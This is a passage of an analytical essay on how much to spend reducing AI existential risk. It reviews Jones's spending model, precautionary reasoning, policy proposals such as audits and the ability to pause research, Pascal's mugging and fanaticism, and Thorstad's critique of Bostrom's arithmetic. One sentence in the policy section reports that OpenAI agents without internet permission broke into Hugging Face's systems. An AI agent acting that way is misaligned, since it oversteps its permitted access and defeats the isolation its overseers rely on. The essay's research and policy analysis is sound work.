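In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to answer this question for the United States, starting from a value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). As a precedent, he cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

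In his model, extinction may occur once, at the end of a period of several years. If people spend x in each of those years, the risk falls from its initial level, δ₀, to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where φ is the share of the risk that money can remove and α measures how effective the money is. People choose x by weighing the consumption they give up against the better chance of living on. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1% and the period is ten years. Money can remove at most half of the risk, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. Future generations count for nothing.

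Jones finds that the best choice in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
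| As many future people as there are people now also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the remaining third, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones believes the right amount is far above what anyone spends now.

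The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model appears to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If we include the cost of every year and keep the other baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%, and at a 5% risk the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. The best amount would presumably also be zero in many more of the simulations.

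Jones may still be right that people spend far too little, because his assumption about effectiveness is a guess, and a rather pessimistic one for small sums. In his baseline case, $1 billion would remove about one part in 45,000 of the removable risk. The first billion might remove much more if it paid for the most obvious precautions.

Chalmers's hundred thinkers are easy to justify even if the case for spending several per cent of GDP fails. Employing a hundred researchers for ten years at $200,000 a year each would cost $200 million. If the American government counted only its own 340 million citizens and valued each life at $10 million, the programme would pay for itself by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 17 million. With a baseline risk of one in 1,000, the researchers would need to reduce it by only about one part in 17,000.

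### Learning before deciding

Research can be worth paying for even if it does nothing to make AI safer, because it may prevent a bad decision. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs $10 billion, and the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. A government that has to decide immediately should take the precaution, since the average risk is 2.55% and the expected loss is $25.5 billion.

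If the government could first find out which figure was right, it would take the precaution only if the risk was 5%. If the risk was 0.1%, it would accept an expected loss of $1 billion. Its average cost would be

½ × $10 billion + ½ × $1 billion = $5.5 billion,

instead of $10 billion. Finding out is therefore worth up to $4.5 billion.

The information has this value only if it arrives before the decision and could change it. Philosophical work on whether machines could in principle be superintelligent might take decades and change no policy. Measuring how quickly AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work could be useful within months.

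People can use the same reasoning to argue for delay. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that postponing the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its potential harm is irreversible. A society that waits can still adopt the technology later. But precautions can come too late. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, a government that waited for clear evidence might have no time to pass a law or train inspectors.

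### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody has a reliable probability. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people would object to applying the same rule to AI, where it supports research and moderate spending. Under its strong form, anyone who wants to do something that might be very dangerous must first show that it is safe. That would stop the development of more capable AI, because nobody can currently show that it is safe.

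The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out every option, including the precautions themselves, because all of them carry risks. A ban on a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. A halt to AI development might delay cures for many diseases or give the lead to a less careful developer. Sunstein thinks people find clear guidance in the principle only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

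He does accept a narrower principle for catastrophes. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as people also consider the precaution's drawbacks and any new risks it creates. If the worst result of halting AI development is a delay in finding cures, and the worst result of continuing is extinction, this rule favours a halt. But if a halt might also lead to extinction, for example because a reckless developer ignored it, the worst outcomes are equally bad and the rule favours neither option. The choice then depends on which option is more likely to lead to extinction, so it still requires estimating probabilities.

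Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt that the published probabilities are fit for policy, give another reason for caution about restrictions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say a policy needs stronger justification if it restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal democratic process. A law that stopped companies from releasing capable models would meet at least the first two conditions, and an emergency order to the same effect would meet all three.

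Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that such restrictions would work for long. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to make, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, governments would have to restrict openly released models, then online access to the others, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. The request is reasonable, but their argument mainly concerns people who misuse AI. A government worried about a company losing control of its own system might need to restrict only the few companies with enough computing power to build one.

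### Measures that need no precise probability

Some measures are worth taking whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. Chan and colleagues propose three groups of policies, the first mainly intended to gather information. Governments would require the leading AI companies to report how much of their research AI systems do, how fast progress is and what has gone wrong. The companies would also report how they divide their research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate r more accurately, and only the companies have them. Auditors might also work inside the companies, much as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. All this would cost little compared with AI development, and it would help whichever side turned out to be right, optimists or pessimists.

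Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways of slowing an intelligence explosion. Regulators might limit how fast capabilities can increase, or prepare to pause particular research in a data centre. They might also require companies to run some tests on networks with no connection to the outside world. Ordinary isolation may not be enough. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working alone, and had no permission to use the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

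A government needs less evidence to prepare for a pause than to order one. It could develop the tools now and use them only if research began to accelerate sharply. However, a government with the power to pause AI research may misuse it. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let officials slow down every company except one they favoured. Preparing for a pause therefore needs a stronger justification than collecting data does, even if the government never orders a pause.

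The third group of policies would help society adapt. It includes emergency plans, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards on governments' use of AI. Many of these take years to establish, so governments would have to start before they knew whether an intelligence explosion was coming.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, centre their approach on adaptation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan gives examples, such as using AI to find security weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, paying experts who report such weaknesses, and screening orders for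 synthetic DNA. These measures would also protect against ordinary criminals, so they could be worth their cost even if a singularity never came.

The two approaches partly overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan support requirements for transparency and auditing, and Kapoor and colleagues want early warning of recursive self-improvement. They are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, which a computer can't simply check for a correct answer. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and a run of accepted papers would be a reason for governments to consider stronger measures.

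Resilience is easy to justify but has limits as a defence against extinction. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Defenders could therefore fall behind even with equally good AI, and they would be much worse off against a superintelligence far more capable than their own systems. Most resilience measures also rely on survivors to repair the damage, so only those that stop an attack early, such as DNA screening, could help prevent extinction.

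## Is the argument a Pascal's mugging?

The figure of 80,000 expected lives came from a one in 100,000 chance of saving everyone. Some critics say spending money on such odds means falling for a "Pascal's mugging", a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige someone to make an absurd sacrifice. If they are right, better estimates won't fix the argument, because the mistake is multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes.

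### From the wager to the mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence. A believer gains eternal happiness if God exists, and any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. Every choice then has some chance of an infinite reward, so arguably the rewards cancel out.

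Yudkowsky saw that finite stakes do not cancel so easily. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of three 7.6 trillion levels high. The number in the threat is vastly larger still.

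The stranger is almost certainly bluffing. But one standard way to make Occam's razor precise is to base a hypothesis's probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, halving the probability for each extra binary digit. Adding one arrow to the threat takes very few digits, so it barely lowers the probability while vastly increasing the number of victims. Anyone who simply multiplies the two will pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He worried about an AI that calculated this way without that reluctance, and he had no solution.

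Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, does without the exotic numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth about one happy day. He promises to bring back many times the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses, since the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay. So the mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected gain of

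1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days

for the price of one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

One could object that Pascal shouldn't assign the same probability to every promise, because larger promises deserve less trust. But expected value favours paying a cost c for a probability p of receiving a payoff V whenever pV is greater than c. If he sets no upper limit on V, a large enough promise will always meet this condition unless p falls at least as fast as V grows, and it is hard to explain why p always should.

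### The charge against warnings about the singularity

Bostrom himself later published figures that make the argument look like a Pascal's mugging. *Existential Risk* supposes that humanity could live on Earth for another billion years, long enough for ten quadrillion lives. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would do a hundred times as much good as saving a million people. Nobody could measure a change that small, and anyone with a story about how a project might help prevent extinction could claim to have achieved it. If a critic divides the probability by a thousand, supporters can reply that people may settle other planets, which would make the stakes more than a thousand times larger. The strongest form of the charge is that, with stakes this large, no evidence about the probabilities could change the conclusion.

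In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) builds a new mugging from these figures. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague. He says the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story a probability of one in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation.

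The mugger then warns Pascal that from now on every choice he makes will be a mugging. If he drives to one shop rather than another, he might crash into a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal objects that one can invent such a story about any action, so the stories cancel out. The mugger answers that they would have to balance exactly, because even the slightest imbalance would outweigh everything else Pascal cares about.

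### Is it enough that the risk is high?

A common reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging confuses two probabilities, as some supporters of AI safety work have pointed out. People who warn about AI often say the charge fails because the risk is not tiny. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put it at 5%, far above one in 10 quadrillion.

They illustrate the mistake with a story in which everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send all people to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is about one chance in a quadrillion that he can do it, but ten quadrillion people are waiting for the result. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

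Nobody would hand over a wallet on hearing that. The 50% is the baseline risk, the chance of disaster if you do nothing. Whether you are being mugged depends on the probability of making a difference, which is the amount by which your action changes the baseline risk:

| Baseline risk | Share of the risk that the action removes | Probability of making a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | one part in a quadrillion | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
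| 10% | one part in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | one part in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

A high baseline risk is therefore a good answer to the objection only when someone can remove a reasonable share of that risk. Governments probably can, since they could regulate or stop the largest AI projects, so a 5% risk largely answers the objection when the question is whether a country should take the danger seriously. For one person choosing a career or a charity, the main question is still whether their choice would noticeably reduce the risk. Some sceptics say this was always their point, and that they don't donate to AI safety because they doubt the donation would change anything.

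The supporters who tell the coin story think that an individual's chances are small but not tiny. The outcome is still undecided, and almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of a leading AI company. Policymakers also agree to meetings more readily than people expect, and in the United States neither party has yet made AI safety its own cause. These are good reasons to think the probability is far above one in a quadrillion, but they don't show how far above. If each person in a chain of four has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message works one time in 10,000. At 1% each, it works one time in 100 million. People with the opposite message can also reach leaders through acquaintances.

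Individual efforts can also add up. If 10,000 people together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average. It would be odd to say that all 10,000 should do the work but that each has good reason to refuse. The mugger can't use this argument, because all the payments he collects depend on the same doubtful claim that he has magical powers, and if he has none, more payments achieve nothing.

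None of this establishes how large the probability must be before someone should devote a career to the problem. People wear seat belts against unlikely accidents because buckling up takes almost no effort, while a career takes decades that could go to something else. Some of the work might also increase the danger, and that added risk has to be subtracted from the work's expected benefit.

### Odds of one in a million

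Another defence is that sensible people act on small probabilities all the time. The online reference entry *Pascal's mugging* compares the case for reducing existential risk with the case for voting, which few people regard as a mugging. Suppose that 10 million people vote in a close election, so that each has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding it, and that the better government would be worth $500 to each of the country's 20 million inhabitants. A vote is then worth

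$500 × 20 million ÷ 10 million = $1,000

to the country as a whole, though only a two-hundredth of a cent to the voter.

Safety engineers deal with similar odds. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and such failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still pay for aircraft that can fly on one engine and train pilots to land that way, although each training session probably prevents only a tiny fraction of a crash. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity, and most people are glad they do, even though the chance of an impact is about one in a million per century or less.

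Voting may not be the best of these examples, since voters also help to keep democracy going, whether or not they decide the result. A more serious problem is that estimates for AI, unlike those for aircraft and asteroids, are largely guesswork. If someone guesses that a research project has a one in a million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, the true figure could easily be a thousand times lower. Spectacular claims with little evidence are usually exaggerated, so it makes sense to lower the guess before multiplying it by the stakes. This could greatly weaken the case for the project, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

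These examples show that odds of around one in a million can justify action, but they don't settle what to do about odds of one in 10 quadrillion. It is also unclear which odds to look at, because people can divide the same risk in different ways. If crossing a British road without looking carries about eight chances in a million of injury, someone who did it once a day for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of being hurt. Similarly, the $1 billion programme with a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction could pay for 5,000 years of one researcher's work at $200,000 a year. Each year of work would then have only a one in 500 million chance of making the difference, but would still save 16 lives in expectation.

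### A chain of trades

It might seem easy to avoid muggings by giving up expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every alternative has serious costs too. In their example, the devil offers a dying person a series of tickets for more years of life, each good for ten times as many years as the last but slightly less likely to work. A similar chain can start with an action that is certain to save one life. Each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and lowers the probability of success by 1% of its current value:

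| Trades made | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98% | 100 |
| 100 | 37% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 2,300 | 1 in 11 billion | 10²³⁰⁰ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, because letting nine-tenths of the people die to avoid a 1% drop in the chance of success seems absurdly cautious. But someone who accepts all 2,300 trades has given up a certain rescue for one with about a one in ten billion chance of success.

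There are only three ways to respond to this chain of trades. One can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and other philosophers call fanaticism. On this view, however small a chance is, it is better than any given sure finite good if the possible gain is large enough. One can refuse some trade along the way, however many more lives it offers, which they call timidity. Or one can say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas leave this last option mostly to others. Its best-known drawback is that someone whose preferences run in a circle might pay for trade after trade and end up with the original ticket.

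### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) accepts the whole chain of reasoning. He compares spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life with spending it on speculative research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He concludes that the research is better, even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

He gives little weight to the feeling that this is absurd, because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

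His most original argument uses our uncertainty about value that nobody can now affect. Suppose we judge options by the total value of everything that ever happens, and we are extremely uncertain how much value there was in, say, the ancient Indus Valley. If the possible totals are spread widely enough, saving one life for certain hardly changes the chance of reaching any particular total, while a small chance of adding an astronomical number of lives changes it more. The gamble can then give a better chance of reaching each possible total, so almost any theory of choice will favour it.

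Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and would save one life for certain if they knew the history of the Indus Valley, whatever it turned out to be. They know in advance that they would switch to saving the life if years of research revealed that history, but until they have done the research they must prefer the long shot. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. The argument requires very wide uncertainty of a particular mathematical kind, which we may not have about the Indus Valley. He cites work by Christian Tarsney suggesting that we do have it about the number of inhabited planets, at least for chances of one in a billion or more.

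Fanaticism has its own absurd results. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who maximizes expected value should therefore want to trade any prize they win for another play, even though the new gamble is no better than the old one. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face a similar problem even if they reject expected value.

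They also show that, on very weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. They imagine descendants who have almost ruled out infinite payoffs and must decide whether to use vast resources to build an excellent society that lasts for a finite time or to search for a way to achieve something infinite. Fanatics would keep searching, even as they became more and more certain that they would fail.

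Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, draws a different lesson from the paradox. He treats decision theory as a tool that people can rationally put aside when it gives bad results, as it does when values are huge. Most people would respond to the mugger this way, but the approach gives less guidance about AI, where people disagree about whether the theory's result is bad.

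### Putting a limit on value

The simplest way to refuse some of the trades is to say there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. If no outcome could be worth more than a trillion times the contents of Pascal's wallet, then a one in 10 quadrillion chance of any outcome is worth at most a ten-thousandth of those contents, so he can refuse the trade.

A limit may be plausible for one person's happiness, but it is harder to accept for other people's lives. As the total approaches the limit, each additional life saved has to count for less, although it matters just as much to the person who lives it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty today would have only trivial value.

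A limit on value doesn't rule out every strange bet either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was wonderful too. If the historians are right, the world is already near the limit, and a modest benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. Policymakers might then do better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the history books are a fraud, because in that unlikely case the world would be further from the limit and the help would add more value.

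Moral uncertainty causes a further problem. Suppose you are 99% confident in a theory that limits value and 1% confident in one that doesn't, and you combine them by weighting the value each assigns by your confidence in it. The combined value then has no limit, so a large enough payoff will still decide what you do. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could take this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way.

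### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however large the payoff. He argues that people who maximise expected utility may needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". Long shots pay off on average only over an enormous number of attempts, and each of us has one short life. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason to avoid long shots when acting for your own benefit but is less convincing in ethics, where countless people make decisions that affect the same world.

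The rule also needs careful wording. Any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so under a careless version we would ignore everything. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only outcomes so good or so bad that the probability of anything at least as extreme falls below the threshold. But the rule then treats probabilities on either side of the threshold very differently. If the probability of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold, that prospect is no better than creating a single life with a probability a few trillionths of a percent higher, just above the threshold.

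Thresholds cause the most trouble when many people act. Suppose that 10 million people can each do something with an independent one in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that everyone ignores chances below one in a million. Nobody does anything. If they all acted, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The philosopher Pruss (2022) suggests applying the threshold to whole policies instead of single decisions. The policy of acting then passes easily. A policy of paying muggers still fails, because even with 10 million muggers, each with an independent one in 10 quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the chance that at least one is truthful is only about one in a billion. This separates the cases the way most people would want. But it isn't obvious which acts belong to the same policy, and no individual can choose for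 10 million others. If the policy is broad enough, such as "support every long shot that might save the world", nearly anything will pass.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either back to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help. Kosonen (2022) describes a money pump, a series of trades that can exploit people who ignore small probabilities.

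Even a workable rule for ignoring tiny probabilities might not do much to weaken longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the distant future. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring tiny probabilities protects us from the mugger without undermining longtermism.

### Which arguments need fanaticism?

We can test an argument for acting on the singularity by making its probabilities a million times smaller. If we count only people now alive, the $1 billion programme would then save 0.08 lives in expectation instead of 80,000, and nobody would pay for it, so this version of the argument depends on the odds, as it should. If we count ten quadrillion future people, the same programme still saves 100,000 lives in expectation at the reduced odds of one in 100 billion. Anyone who still recommends it at those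 odds, and at any lower odds as long as the future might be large enough, is relying on fanaticism or something very close to it.

Chalmers's argument does not depend on fanaticism. A 1% chance of a singularity is easily large enough for ordinary prudence to apply, and he asks only that some people think about it. The case for government precautions need not depend on fanaticism either, as long as its supporters count mainly people alive today and can show that the precautions would remove a noticeable share of the risk. A limit on value would make little difference to this case, unless the limit was so low that eight billion deaths were hardly worse than one billion.

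A threshold below which chances are ignored could make more difference. With a baseline risk of one in 1,000, a programme that removed one ten-thousandth of it would have a one in 10 million chance of preventing extinction. For $1 billion, it would save 800 lives in expectation, at $1.25 million each, which is cheap by the standards of American agencies. Someone who ignored chances below one in a million would still reject it. That person could support Chalmers's hundred researchers only if the researchers removed at least a thousandth of the risk, although one part in 17,000 would be enough to cover their cost.

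Fanaticism is needed only to justify enormous sacrifices for the sake of the far future alone, whatever the odds. Someone might argue, for example, that people now alive should accept poverty for a one-in-a-trillion improvement in humanity's prospects. Wilkinson's reasoning could support such a demand, and his arguments are good enough that we shouldn't dismiss it as just a mistake about probability. But a person who rejects fanaticism has no reason to accept the demand, and can still take the singularity seriously.

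## Are the stakes counted correctly, and could acting make things worse?

Even someone who accepts fanaticism needs two further claims to justify demanding great sacrifices for the far future. The future must be enormous if humanity survives the present danger, and the sacrifices must make catastrophe less likely.

### How large could the future be?

The ten quadrillion lives in the story of the stranger in the pub come from Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and they are his lowest estimate, which assumes that people stay on Earth, a billion at a time. His two larger estimates add the settlement of space and then minds that run on computers. If a life lasts a century, they come to the following:

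| Future | Possible lives | Cut in extinction risk worth a billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 million |
| People settle other star systems | 10³² | 1 in 10²³ |
| Most minds run on computers | 10⁵² | 1 in 10⁴³ |

Bostrom argues that the last estimate matters even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then, he writes, be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. In *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a puzzled reader repeated the sum and got

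10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

The reader is right, and Bostrom's figure is ten billion times too low. Correcting it only strengthens his conclusion, but it is worrying that an error of that size makes no practical difference to the argument.

Bostrom derives a rule of thumb called "maxipok" from these numbers. Under this rule, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He adds that the rule is not absolute because there are other moral ends.

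### The value of one safer century

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as present ones and that we should maximise expected value, but he disputes Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom multiplies a small cut in risk by all the lives the Earth could hold, as if averting one catastrophe would secure the next billion years. But the survivors would still face other dangers in later centuries.

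Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of getting through the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so if a century counts only when humanity survives it, the future is worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, that comes to four centuries. At 0.1%, it comes to 999.

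Now suppose that some effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century plus the value of everything afterwards:

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

The effort raises the chance of survival by fr, so it is worth

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk has dropped out of the answer. An effort that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, however high or low the risk is:

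| Risk per century | Increase in the chance of survival | Value of surviving this century | Value of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | 0.1 percentage points | 100 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points | 1,000 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

When the risk is higher, efforts to reduce it can remove more of it, but they also protect a shorter future. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century.

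If Earth has a billion people and the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century secures five centuries on average, or five billion lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 50 lives, whereas Bostrom equates that cut with 100 million. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century.

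In this model, high estimates of the risk weaken the case for acting for the sake of the far future, though people who cite them usually do so to make the problem sound more urgent. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth six months, while the same cut to a 0.2% risk is worth 50 years.

### Growth and lasting protection

The simple model may undervalue the future, since later centuries could hold more people with better lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of a century grow. In the linear version, the tenth century is worth 10 times as much as the present one; in the quadratic version, 100 times; and in the cubic version, 1,000 times. Cubic growth is what one might expect if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth the following number of present-day centuries:

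| Growth in value | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth can make the stakes astronomical, but only if the risk is low. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth is realistic. Demographers expect the population to shrink eventually, and expansion into space would have to start soon to make much difference.

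Present efforts might also protect later centuries. If an effort permanently cut a 20% risk per century by a tenth, it would be worth five-ninths of a century. Permanently cutting the risk by 90% would be worth 45 centuries, but it is hard to think of anything people could do today that would still have such an effect in a million years.

Thorstad applies the same corrections to a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from engineered diseases by 1%. Under one of their three models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk per century from all causes and that the money reduces risk only in this century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. If the total risk is 1% per century, the cost is $1,800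 to $5,000, and the programme remains a better buy than the charities only under the model that is most pessimistic about disease.

None of this affects the benefits to people now alive. The $1 billion programme with a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction would still save an expected 80,000 of them. If the risk from all causes stays at 20% per century, counting future generations raises that figure about fivefold, to 400,000. On Bostrom's lowest estimate, it would rise more than a millionfold.

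### Will the dangerous period end?

Thorstad's results depend on the risk staying high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested instead that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it, and that the survivors become much safer.

Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries instead of five. An effort that removes a tenth of this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it is worth

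0.02 × 10,000 = 200 centuries,

or 2,000 times as much as before. The value falls quickly if the danger lasts longer or the later risk is higher:

| Centuries at a 20% risk | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should try hard to survive, but the second is almost certain to die whatever happens and would do better to enjoy the time left.

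Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short period of danger and finds none convincing. The first is that humanity may become wiser. He replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. For example, if the world's nations acted as one, they would care about everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But the largest nations already contain more than a twentieth of humanity, so they would value survival at most twenty times as much as they do now.

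The second reason is economic. In a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner, people care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive as they grow richer, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could push one towards it.

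The third reason is that people may settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Settlers on Mars would have little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out a fourth possibility, that AI itself might end the danger. The omission is reasonable in a paper about existential risk in general, but it matters a great deal here. A superintelligence that shared human values and had no serious rivals might prevent wars, detect engineered diseases and stop anyone from building a dangerous successor.

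### An aligned superintelligence

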